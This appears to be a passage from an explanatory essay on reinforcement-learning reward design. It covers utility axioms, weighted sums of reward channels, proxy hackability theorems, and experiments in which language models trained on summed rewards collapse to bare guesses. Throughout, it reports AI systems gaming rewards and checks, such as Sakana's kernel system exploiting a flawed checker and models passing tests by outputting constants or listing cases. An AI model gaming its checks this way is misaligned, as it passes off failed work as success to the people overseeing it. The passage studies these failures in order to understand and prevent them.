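Reinforcement learning often concerns a sequence of actions, so a theory of reward has to cover whole histories. The four axioms already provide a reward of a kind. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t, taken after a history h, as the change in utility that it brings:

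r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, which a limited system may be unable to remember. Researchers usually assume a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step. To guarantee that such a reward exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It concerns two histories that begin with the same extra step. Adding that step must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward for which

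u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

The reward hypothesis is therefore true of some goals and false of others. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge the psychological evidence that people often don't behave as the axioms require. They reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it, so a person who acts inconsistently might still be able to state a consistent goal.

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), describes simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, an agent must cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. Another works like two rooms that each contain a red and a blue button. The agent should press red in one room and blue in the other, in either order. For both acceptable policies to be optimal, red and blue must be equally good in each room. But then pressing red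 twice or blue twice is just as good, so the reward doesn't express the task.

Abel and colleagues also tested 200 random tasks at each setting in very small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and these tasks became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples without saying in general which tasks fail, and derives conditions for three classes of task, including those with several objectives.

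These limits matter less for the mathematics model than for a robot with a short memory. Bowling and colleagues show that the two-button task breaks their fifth axiom, and they cite later work that solves the task by adding information to the agent's description of its situation. The checks on a mathematics response cover the whole response, so the reward can depend on everything the model wrote. Abel and colleagues also prove a more widely relevant result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer therefore needs to know where a system will operate before choosing its reward.

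When the goal is one particular policy, with a fixed action for each situation, a suitable reward always exists. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) observes that the designer can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But writing down this reward requires knowing the right action in every situation, and a designer who knew that would have little need for training.

### Limits on an average

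Developers are more likely to run into trouble with goals that set a minimum standard. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one reward while keeping the average of another above a threshold can violate both independence and continuity. A hypothetical developer might, for example, want as many short responses as possible, provided that at least 80 percent of all responses are right.

| Policy | Right | Short | Meets the condition |
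|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| B | 70% | 90% | No |
| C | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| A half the time, C half the time | 90% | 25% | Yes |
| B half the time, C half the time | 85% | 45% | Yes |

The developer prefers A to B because B makes too many mistakes. But when each is mixed equally with C, the developer prefers the mixture containing B, because both mixtures are accurate enough and that one has more short responses. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function for individual responses can express the developer's goal.

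Defenders and critics draw opposite lessons from such cases. Discussing a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, Bowling and colleagues accept that a reward with several dimensions can express more goals than a scalar one, but note that the extra goals all violate at least one axiom. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, a designer loses nothing by giving those goals up. A critic can answer that a limit on the average error rate is an ordinary, sensible goal, and that the independence axiom is too strict if it rules out such a limit.

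### The trade-off behind every choice

A more practical defence of scalar reward is that a developer who refuses to set an exchange rate still has to release a model. Releasing the more accurate of the two policies compared earlier means giving up seventy short responses in every hundred to gain ten right answers. If the developer is applying a constant rate, one right answer must be worth at least seven short responses. The trade-off exists whether or not the developer states the rate, but leaving it unstated makes the decision harder for others to examine.

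Stating a rate of exchange between right answers and short responses also helps to prevent waste. Suppose a developer turns down seventy more short responses a day on one product to avoid losing ten right answers, but gives up ten right answers a day on another product to gain forty short responses. Reversing both decisions would produce thirty more short responses a day with the same total number of right answers. A developer who applied the same rate to both products would not have made both decisions.

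The calculation assumes that a right answer is worth the same in both products. If the first gives medical advice and the second helps with crosswords, both decisions may be sensible. A single number could still represent them, but it would have to depend on the setting, and a fixed set of weights does not.

One decision also does not reveal an exact rate, because any rate above seven short responses per right answer would explain the choice of the more accurate model. The practical argument gives developers a good reason to write down their trade-offs and check them for consistency, but it does not show that a weighted sum is the right way to express them.

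### A compromise that no weights select

The earlier example, in which no weights select the compromise, is starker with three policies that score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on correctness and brevity. With weights of w and 1 − w, the balanced policy always totals 0.4, while one of the extremes always totals at least 0.5. The balanced policy therefore always loses, even though it is the only one that scores above zero on both.

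A defender of weighted sums can reply that the balanced policy should lose. Choosing between the two extreme policies by a fair coin toss before each response gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced policy's (0.4, 0.4) on both channels.

The reply works when a good result in one case makes up for a poor one in another. A company that cares only about how many problems its system solves each month and the total computing cost can let the system spend heavily on some problems and almost nothing on others. But a nurse checking a dose in an emergency needs an answer that is both right and short enough to read in time. Half of the responses from the coin toss would be right but too long, and the other half would be short but wrong, so the nurse could use none of them.

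A different scalar reward, the lower of the two scores on each response, favours the balanced policy. In the table, this policy is assumed to score 0.4 on both channels every time.

| Choice | Average scores | Equally weighted sum | Average of the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct, never brief | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always brief, never correct | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin toss between those two | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
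| Balanced | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

One number can therefore capture what the nurse needs, but it can't be a weighted sum. If the checks were yes-or-no, even the balanced policy's averages would be ambiguous. The policy might pass both checks in the same 40 percent of responses, or pass correctness in 40 percent and brevity in a different 40 percent. A weighted sum gives 0.4 in either case, while averaging the lower of each response's two scores gives 0.4 in the first case and 0 in the second.

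The coin toss is also a weak defence of weighted sums, because weighted sums do not favour it. With equal weights, it only ties with the policy that is always correct and never brief, and with any other weights one of the extremes wins. A developer who wants balance over the long run might rank the coin toss above the balanced policy, and the balanced policy above both extremes. That ranking violates independence, which requires that an option that beats each of two others also beats a coin toss between them. As with the limit on average accuracy, no score for individual responses can express this goal.

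Weighted sums can find some compromises. If the balanced policy scored (0.6, 0.6), it would have the highest total for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Weighted sums miss a compromise when a mixture of the extremes scores better on average.

### Judging responses as a whole

Chang's middle position is that people can compare options choice by choice without a common unit, but each comparison must be made for some purpose or in some respect. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* quotes Chang's remark that a stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, since it must be greater in something such as mass or length. For Chang's job offer, the comparison might be about which choice would lead to a better life.

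This position supports an argument for training chatbots with a single reward model. Developers often want a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. If they train one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness, a 3 from the first can't be compared with a 2 from the second until someone decides how to weight them, and weights that work on familiar requests may fail on new ones. Yet people can easily judge that refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it. The argument concludes that developers should ask people which response is better for humanity overall and train one reward model on the answers. Each person would consider both help and harm without scoring them separately.

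The proposal rejects adding signals together but keeps the single number, because a reward model trained on overall comparisons still gives each response one score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method also derives its numbers from comparisons. The prediction that such a model would cope better with new requests needs testing. The people making the comparisons also cannot observe the benefit to humanity, so they must guess it from the text of a response. They may disagree about how to weigh help against harm, and the final score would not show how they weighed them.

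The two designs can overlap. A developer can train one reward model on a mix of helpfulness examples and harmlessness examples. That model could learn a different trade-off for each kind of request, even though no one compared responses against a single overall goal.

### From a possible number to an actual reward

Finding a utility function takes far more information than choosing weights. Ten yes-or-no channels allow 1,024 reward profiles, and a utility function can give each one its own value, while a weighted sum has only ten weights. Using only the weights is justified only if the value of each channel does not depend on the others, and the developer who saw no value in a short wrong answer violated this condition with just two channels. Bowling and colleagues provide an efficient procedure for constructing a reward, but it starts from preferences that already satisfy the axioms. Developers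 who choose weights by hand or by trial and error have not established that their preferences satisfy them.

A nearly correct reward may still be unsafe. Skalse and colleagues showed that a reward is hackable if it ranks even one pair of stochastic policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is constant. The theorems show that a suitable number can exist for a designer whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but they don't show that a sum with weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 is that number.

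## The case that faulty measurement is to blame

A third view is that reward hacking starts with faults in the individual scores, before anyone combines them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and trace many of them to objectives that capture human intent imperfectly. They give the example of a household robot rewarded for minimising visible clutter, which might hide things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. That reward has only one channel, so combining signals can't be the cause. On this view, developers should work on better checks, and an extra channel may help by covering something the others miss.

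### How strict a safe proxy has to be

The most general support for this view comes from a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. It shows that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are hackable unless one is constant or both rank every policy alike. The theorem applies to any proxy, however many channels it has. A system can learn nothing from a constant proxy, so the only safe proxy worth using is one that ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

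The reason is that a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion. Here are invented scores for the mathematics model.

| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always right and short | 1 | 1 |
| Always right but long | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right and short 75% of the time, otherwise wrong | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The proxy puts the first three behaviours in the correct order. But switching from always writing long, right answers to the mixture in the last row raises the proxy from 0.6 to 0.75 and lowers the true reward from 0.9 to 0.75. The two rewards place the long answer at different points between the worst result and the best, and a mixture that falls between those points reverses the order. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in larger problems, because a policy's expected reward is always a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each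 situation. The theorem still holds when only policies that come close to the best score are considered, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation.

The stricter theorem does not hold if the system must choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues found that an imperfect but safe proxy always exists in that case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this second result, which holds only if the list is sufficiently varied. If there are only two policies and the true reward ranks one above the other, any proxy that does not rate them equally either matches that ranking or reverses it. A language model can shift its probabilities by any amount, so the stricter theorem is the relevant one for language models.

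Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts every reversed pair of policies, including pairs that training would never encounter. For example, a dishwashing reward would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. They suggest ignoring reversals that reduce the true reward only slightly, or weighting each reversal by its probability. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive, and argues that a better one would say what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. The theorem therefore shows that a single channel is not exempt from reward hacking, but it doesn't show how often single channels fail.

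### Failures with one check

A system that the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in February 2025 may be an example. It automatically wrote and repeatedly revised CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to make them faster. Sakana later acknowledged that the code for checking the kernels had a flaw, and that the system had exploited it to obtain some of the reported gains in speed. The flawed check is enough to explain the false results. Whether adding speed and correctness into one score also contributed depends on how the score treated correctness. If a kernel had to pass the check before its speed counted, the system gained by getting past the check, since speed could not make up for errors.

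*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, scored a robot's attempts at an assembly task with a single yes-or-no reward. The model often output yes before the robot had finished. Over training, the reward increased, but the robot never completed the task.

Checks written as code can fail in the same way. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. In one, the check tested answers only on examples the model had seen, so the model could earn the reward by listing cases instead of finding the general rule. In the other, loosely written formal specifications let models raise their rate of verified solutions without solving the intended problems.

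Even a small error in a reward can lead to reward hacking. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate goal on its way to a final goal worth M. After reaching the final goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at the intermediate goal. Suppose that M is 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps. Reaching the final goal then earns an average of about 0.1 per step, while waiting at the intermediate goal earns 5, so an agent that maximises the proxy waits there forever. Critics of adding signals together could also cite this example, because developers often add small rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, as the makers of CoastRunners did with the targets along the route.

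### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to things that people value but the reward omits. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. Limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

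They prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it further, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and increase the proxy again. The robot lowers the omitted attributes only to free up resources, not because it is averse to them.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can total at most 100. Suppose, with invented figures, that the four start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. The outcome then depends on how many of these attributes the proxy includes, each weighted equally.

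| Attributes in the proxy | Final level of each one included | Final level of the others | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | none left out | 20 |

Each added channel improves the result, and the complete sum gives the best possible outcome. In this case the designer's own goal is a plain sum with the same weights, so adding the channels together does no harm, and all of the harm comes from the channels left out.

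The example also shows why early success can mislead. With revenue and engagement as the only channels, the robot might pass through a state where all four attributes are at 5 and utility is 20, before it pushes diversity and well-being down to zero. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises at first and then falls, ending in a loss whichever pair of attributes the proxy includes.

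The case for extra channels is weaker than the table suggests, because three channels out of four still leave the designer worse off than at the start. A second theorem covers worlds where changing any attribute far enough becomes either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute in such a world can fall low enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. No set of checks for a chatbot or a news feed is likely to cover every attribute that matters.

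Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose remedies that do not require a complete proxy. The robot could hold every omitted attribute at its present level, although this is hard when nobody has a list of them. The person could also keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at the time, relative to the resources they use. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond and does not waste resources. Combining the two methods produces the best outcome in their model, even if the proxy never covers more than two attributes at once.

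### When an extra channel helps

The recommender example assumes that every added channel is measured perfectly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the check on a new channel is weak. They trained models of four sizes, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, to answer questions about images. The model had to decide whether to answer each question or, if the request was risky, refuse.

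The first reward scored only the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusal. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword-based reward for citing visual evidence and penalties for describing things that were not in the image. A much larger model then judged which responses showed reward hacking.

| Model size | Structure only | With answer check | With answer check and keyword check on evidence |
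|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer check reduced hacking at every size, which supports the idea that extra channels can help. The evidence check raised it again at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. A model could satisfy that check by mentioning likely objects without looking for them. In a separate chart-reading task, Yao and colleagues added a visual-evidence reward that used a vision-language model to judge whether the evidence was in the image, and the rate of hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

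Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check decides whether the extra reward helps. The result supports this, but the keyword check and the model judge worked on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The model that supplied the evidence reward for the charts also counted the hacking later, so it could have missed any trick that fooled it during training. The answer check relied on keywords too and still helped a great deal, so a crude check is not always harmful. Its effect may depend on what the reward lacked before. The answer check removed the easy option of refusing everything, while the evidence check gave the model a new way to earn points.

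*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states that every component added to shape a model's behaviour is one more thing the policy could exploit. Zhang and colleagues report that a model meant to query a database of facts was rewarded for including the retrieved names in its answer, which led it to make one query, copy a name and stop. But Verma describes a search agent that collapsed when accuracy was its only reward, so the number of reward channels alone does not predict the outcome.

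### Wrong weights as one fault among several

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) compares nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated problems: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. It sorts the faults into three kinds. A misweighted proxy contains the right goals but gets their relative importance wrong. An ontological error uses a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. An error of scope measures the right thing in too small an area, such as congestion on motorways but not on local streets.

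One of the traffic simulations shows how an ontological error works. The agent controlled a car joining a busy motorway, and its reward used average speed in place of journey time. Small models merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the waiting car never completed its journey.

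The true reward fell with one of the four misweighted proxies and four of the other five, which suggests that wrong weights were the less dangerous fault. The numbers are too small to settle the matter, and the count may understate the effect of weights. In Riverraid, a misweighted proxy did no harm as models grew larger but reduced the true reward when training went on for longer. When Pan and colleagues built a test for detecting bad policies, they also labelled most of the policies from two misweighted traffic rewards as problematic.

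More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the nine cases the change was sudden, and the behaviour of smaller models gave little warning of it. This pattern also occurred when the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, so a developer could not rule it out by checking that the two usually rose together. The larger models in Yao and colleagues' experiments hacked less, although the 32-billion-parameter model trained on structure alone still gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9 percent of comparisons. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites recent evidence that hacking becomes more strategic as models become more capable. Both findings could be true, since a more capable model may hack less often but more skilfully.

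### Accurate scores still need weights

Critics of adding can accept all these failures and reply that good measurement doesn't settle the trade-offs. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot gets one point for each room it cleans. Suppose its owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3. The robot detects perfectly which rooms are clean, and the reward includes every room. It will still prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom, for two points, to cleaning the kitchen alone, although the owner would rather have the kitchen. If the kitchen were worth 2 to the owner, the same reward would never put two sets of rooms in the wrong order. The measurements are equally good in both cases, and only the owner's priorities differ.

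Likewise, improving the correctness check would not change which of the two mathematics policies compared earlier wins, because a flawless check would report the same percentages of right answers.

Li and colleagues contrast their work with that of Pan and colleagues and of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on these grounds, saying that the failure they study occurs "with legitimate channels as well as flawed ones". In their small model, equal credit leads training to the short guess. Suppose the developer actually values correctness at wP and brevity at a smaller amount wA, and the success rate on the harder task is ρ. The short guess is then reward hacking exactly when ρ wP is greater than wA. With ρ at 0.9, two developers could use the same two checks and get the same readings, yet the short guess would be reward hacking for a developer whose values are 0.9 and 0.1 and the better choice for one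 whose values are 0.65 and 0.6.

Defenders of the measurement view can answer that the total reward is also a measurement. If it ranks a tidy wrong answer above an untidy right one, it measures the developer's wishes badly, and Pan and colleagues count wrong weights as a form of misspecification. But this makes the view true by definition, since any reward that leads to hacking must then be a faulty measure of something. It also doesn't help the developer decide whether to repair a check or change the weights. The view is more informative if it applies to the separate channels. It then implies that channels which are each sound should remain safe when added together, which an experiment can test.

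## Do sound signals become exploitable when summed?

Such an experiment needs an auxiliary signal that accurately measures a real property and a comparison model trained on the primary signal alone. Li and colleagues had both. They derived a prediction from their small mathematical model, then trained language models to test it.

### The two-channel model in numbers

In the mathematical model, a response is a short guess, a worked solution or something that earns nothing. Suppose that a guess and a worked solution each have a 0.1 chance of being both right and short, which is called joint success. Otherwise, a guess is wrong and a worked solution is long. A worked solution has a 0.9 chance of being right, whatever its length, and this is the primary success rate.

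| Outcome | Short guess | Worked solution | Average of the two scores | True reward, weighted 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 10% | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Right but long | 0% | 81% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but short | 90% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Wrong and long | 0% | 9% | 0 | 0 |

When the two scores are averaged, the guess earns 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 on average and the worked solution earns 0.1 + 0.405 = 0.505. The guess scores higher even though it is right only 10 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the worked solution. The whole difference comes from the 9 percent of worked solutions that earn nothing, since a guess always earns at least half a point. If the developer's true reward weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the guess is worth 0.19 and the worked solution 0.83.

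Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 is the earlier result that average GRPO updates end in the short guess, whatever the starting point. It covers many ways of combining the two scores besides averaging them, provided that swapping the scores leaves the total unchanged, a higher score never lowers the total, and one success earns more than none. The joint success chance and the primary success rate must also both be below 1.

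The proof compares a guess and a worked solution under the same luck. If there is a joint success, both earn the same reward. Otherwise, the guess earns the credit for one success, and the worked solution earns either that credit or nothing. The guess therefore never earns less and sometimes earns more. Raising one response's reward, with the rest of its group unchanged, never lowers its advantage, so guesses have the higher average advantage whatever mix of responses the model produces. Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, guesses have a positive average advantage and useless responses a negative one. The rest of the proof shows that guesses eventually displace all other responses.

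The true reward can rise early in training before it falls. In one calculation, half the responses start out useless, 45 percent are worked solutions and 5 percent are guesses. Worked solutions and guesses both score higher than useless responses, and the more common of the two gains faster, so worked solutions become more common at first and the true reward rises. Once useless responses are rare, guesses begin to replace worked solutions, and the true reward falls towards 0.19. Guesses make up 99 percent of responses after 10,235 updates.

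The theorem establishes where training ends up but not how long it takes to get there. With a joint success chance of 0.8, a primary success rate of 0.5 and an unfavourable start, the guess needs about a million updates to take over. If worked solutions never failed, they would earn the same reward as guesses, and whichever was more common at the start would take over. An update in this model doesn't correspond to a step in a real training run, so only an experiment can show whether the collapse happens within a run of ordinary length.

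### Correctness and a length limit

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps, limiting each response to 512 tokens. The correctness check compared the final answer with the answer key. The brevity check gave 1 to any response under 200 tokens, a target they say a practitioner might add. A model could satisfy both checks at once because short correct solutions existed.

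They tested the models on 1,498 problems kept out of training. Their main measure, pass@4, is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Model and reward | pass@4 | Accuracy of a single attempt | Mean length in tokens | Right and under 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, untrained | 0.076 | 0.049 | 497 | 0.003 |
| 4 billion, correctness only | 0.634 | 0.503 | 310 | 0.118 |
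| 4 billion, equal weights | 0.220 | 0.207 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 1.7 billion, untrained | 0.140 | 0.068 | 479 | 0.006 |
| 1.7 billion, correctness only | 0.481 | 0.310 | 328 | 0.043 |
| 1.7 billion, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.119 | 9 | 0.119 |

With equal weights, both models stopped reasoning and wrote only an answer, about nine tokens long. When asked for the remainder when 46 to the power 925 is divided by 21, the smaller model answered 1. The correct answer is 4, and the model trained on correctness alone found it in 205 tokens. Extra attempts hardly helped the models that had stopped reasoning, which suggests they gave much the same guess each time.

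The larger model's pass@4 of 0.220 is about a third of the score from training on correctness alone, but nearly three times the untrained model's 0.076. The untrained score probably understates what that model could do. Its responses averaged 497 tokens against a limit of 512, so many must have been cut off before reaching an answer, whereas a guess fits within the limit. The run trained on correctness alone is a better comparison because it used the same data, token limit and number of steps.

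In the last column of the table, however, the larger collapsed model did better than the model trained on correctness alone, giving a response that was both right and short 20.7 percent of the time, against 11.8 percent. The nurse who can use only such responses would be better off with the collapsed model. A different combining rule that Li and colleagues propose raised the figure to 33.2 percent.

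In a second mathematics experiment, the auxiliary check rewarded any negative final answer, although only about 5 percent of the correct answers are negative. The 4-billion-parameter model learned to give a negative answer every time, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041. Because that check was unsound by design, the experiment can't show what happens when sound signals are summed. But the flawed check did much more damage than the accurate check on length, which fits the view that measurement quality matters a great deal.

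### Correctness and running time

The same two models also learned to write programs. A program passed the correctness check if it passed all its tests, and the speed check if it used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time on every test it ran. Fast correct programs existed for this task too.

| Model and reward | pass@4 | Mean running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, untrained | 0.459 | 383 ms |
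| 4 billion, correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms |
| 4 billion, equal weights | 0.350 | 63 ms |
| 1.7 billion, untrained | 0.176 | 137 ms |
| 1.7 billion, correctness only | 0.325 | 359 ms |
| 1.7 billion, equal weights | 0.096 | 12 ms |

Here, summing the signals with equal weights left both models worse than before training, although each response could be up to 4,096 tokens long. In one example from Li and colleagues, the program outputs a constant without reading its input.

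The speed check, however, was less sound than it appears. The test procedure ran the largest input last, and only on programs that had passed every earlier test. Wrong programs usually ran only on the smaller inputs, so they could meet the 60-millisecond limit more easily than right ones. This flaw may account for part of the damage. The length experiment doesn't have this problem, because counting tokens works the same way for right and wrong answers.

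### How regular the collapse is

Other models gave more varied results. Li and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, under a stricter limit of 128 tokens. Trained on correctness alone, both reached 76.6 percent accuracy. With equal weights, the smaller model stopped reasoning and gave only answers, and its accuracy fell to 26 to 29 percent. The larger one learned to reason within 128 tokens and was 55 to 62 percent accurate, which many developers might accept in return for much shorter answers.

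Chance seems to have influenced which of these outcomes occurred. Another combining rule in the experiment uses a more elaborate formula, but with two yes-or-no checks it produces exactly the same advantages as the plain sum. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the run with this formula collapsed to bare answers and the run with the plain sum did not. Since the two runs had the same training signal, the difference was most likely due to random variation.

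A model can leave the shortcut, as a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did with 4,096 tokens available and a brevity limit of 512. Its median response length fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then recovered and swung back and forth for the rest of the run. Its final accuracy was 57.9 percent, compared with 70.8 percent when the reward was correctness alone. With the negative-answer check, the same model kept pace with the correctness-only run for most of training, then collapsed to 4.4 percent, which a developer who monitored only the first half would have missed.

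The size of the loss also depends on how well the model could have done by reasoning. On a harder set of problems, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 20.1 percent when rewarded for correctness alone, and the version that had collapsed into guessing still scored 17.2 percent. Guessing lowered its score only slightly because it could solve few of the problems anyway.

Most of these runs left out GRPO's usual penalty on drift from a reference model, which might have restrained the policy. When Li and colleagues added a weak penalty to the equal sum, both smaller Qwen3 models still collapsed. A penalty a hundred times stronger prevented the collapse but also prevented almost all learning.

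The experiments cover a narrow range of conditions. Li and colleagues devised the auxiliary signals for the study, every check was yes-or-no, and the largest model had 30 billion parameters. They set the 200-token limit well below the 310 to 328 tokens the models averaged when trained on correctness alone, which made a conflict between the channels likely. A looser limit or a graded score might do less harm.

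### A looser limit and mixed results

Yuan and colleagues used such a limit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Responses could run to 3,000 tokens and earned the full length score up to 2,800, after which the score fell steadily to zero. The model therefore had ample room to reason and still earn full scores for accuracy, format and length.

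The model still collapsed between steps 35 and 40, with accuracy falling from 0.258 to 0.090 while the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973. Subtracting accuracy from the total leaves the format and length scores, which together rose from 1.187 to 1.883. That gain of 0.696 is about four times the 0.168 drop in accuracy. Responses also became much shorter, although the length score gave no reward for going below 2,800 tokens. Training presumably favored short responses because they almost always closed the tags that the format check required.

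Yuan and colleagues then tested the trained model on three sets of competition problems. Accuracy had fallen from 55.92 to 37.53 percent, while the average of the three criteria had risen from 45.97 to 75.35. The fall was steepest on the hardest problems:

- On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 72.0 percent.
- On problems from the American AMC contests, it fell from 55.3 to 33.8 percent.
- On problems from AIME, a harder contest in the same series, it fell from 26.0 to 6.8 percent. The AIME set has only 30 distinct problems, so this is like going from eight solved problems to two.

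These test scores and the training scores come from different problems, so the gap between 0.090 and 37.53 percent doesn't show that the model recovered after step 40.

The same method gave better results elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues applied equal weights to three kinds of task, with two models for each.

| Task and model | Correctness before | Correctness after | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
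| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 55.92 | 37.53 | format 25.58 to 94.36, length 56.42 to 94.18 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 8.49 | 15.87 | format 19.93 to 97.80, length 68.51 to 97.80 |
| Answers with citations, Qwen3-4B | 37.14 | 38.38 | citations 48.44 to 63.69 |
| Answers with citations, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.74 | 37.42 | citations 46.81 to 81.00 |
| Open-ended requests, Qwen3-4B | 55.25 | 77.23 | helpfulness 55.10 to 78.50, coherence 63.37 to 81.02 |
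| Open-ended requests, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.42 | 79.03 | helpfulness 77.34 to 80.38, coherence 79.49 to 83.61 |

Correctness fell in one of six cases. DeepSeek-Math-7B received the same three mathematics rewards as Qwen3-4B, and its accuracy nearly doubled. Before training, it got few answers right, so its accuracy had little room to fall. It also often ran past the length limit, so learning to finish its responses may have helped it get more answers right.

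The averages for the citation task hide a drop in correctness on one of its two question sets. Correctness rose for both models on ASQA but fell on ELI5, from 22.2 to 18.0 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 21.7 to 14.8 percent for the Llama model. Quoting a relevant passage is easier than finding the exact fact in it. In one response that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model cited the passage containing the answer, "Rob Davies", and wrote fluently about the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

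The improvement on open-ended requests is weaker evidence that adding signals is safe. One reward model supplied all three scores, and they tended to rise and fall together, so there was little opportunity to raise one at the expense of another. The same reward model also scored the final test, so any exploit that raised its scores in training would have raised the test scores too.

Yuan and colleagues' experiment lacks the cleanest comparison, a model trained on accuracy alone. They also trained Qwen3-4B on the same problems and rewards but with reward weights that changed during training, and it reached 60.72 percent accuracy, so neither the problems nor the rewards themselves forced accuracy down. However, the main results come from single runs, and the Llama results above show how much two equivalent runs can differ.

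The training algorithm also mattered. Yuan and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that compares each reward with a second trained model's prediction instead of the group average. With the same equal weights, accuracy ended at 54.34 percent, close to the untrained model's 55.92. The format score reached only 53.47, compared with 94.36 under GRPO, and the length score hardly moved. PPO may have avoided the collapse mainly by changing the model less.

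### A search agent with five rewards

The mathematics experiments use single responses. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its reward had five parts:

reward = F1 + wg × grounding − wc × cost − wr × redundancy − wa × invalid actions

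F1 again measured overlap with the reference answer. Grounding measured whether the answer's words appeared in the passages the agent had retrieved. The three penalties covered the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and badly formed search commands. Each part counted towards the total whether or not the answer was right.

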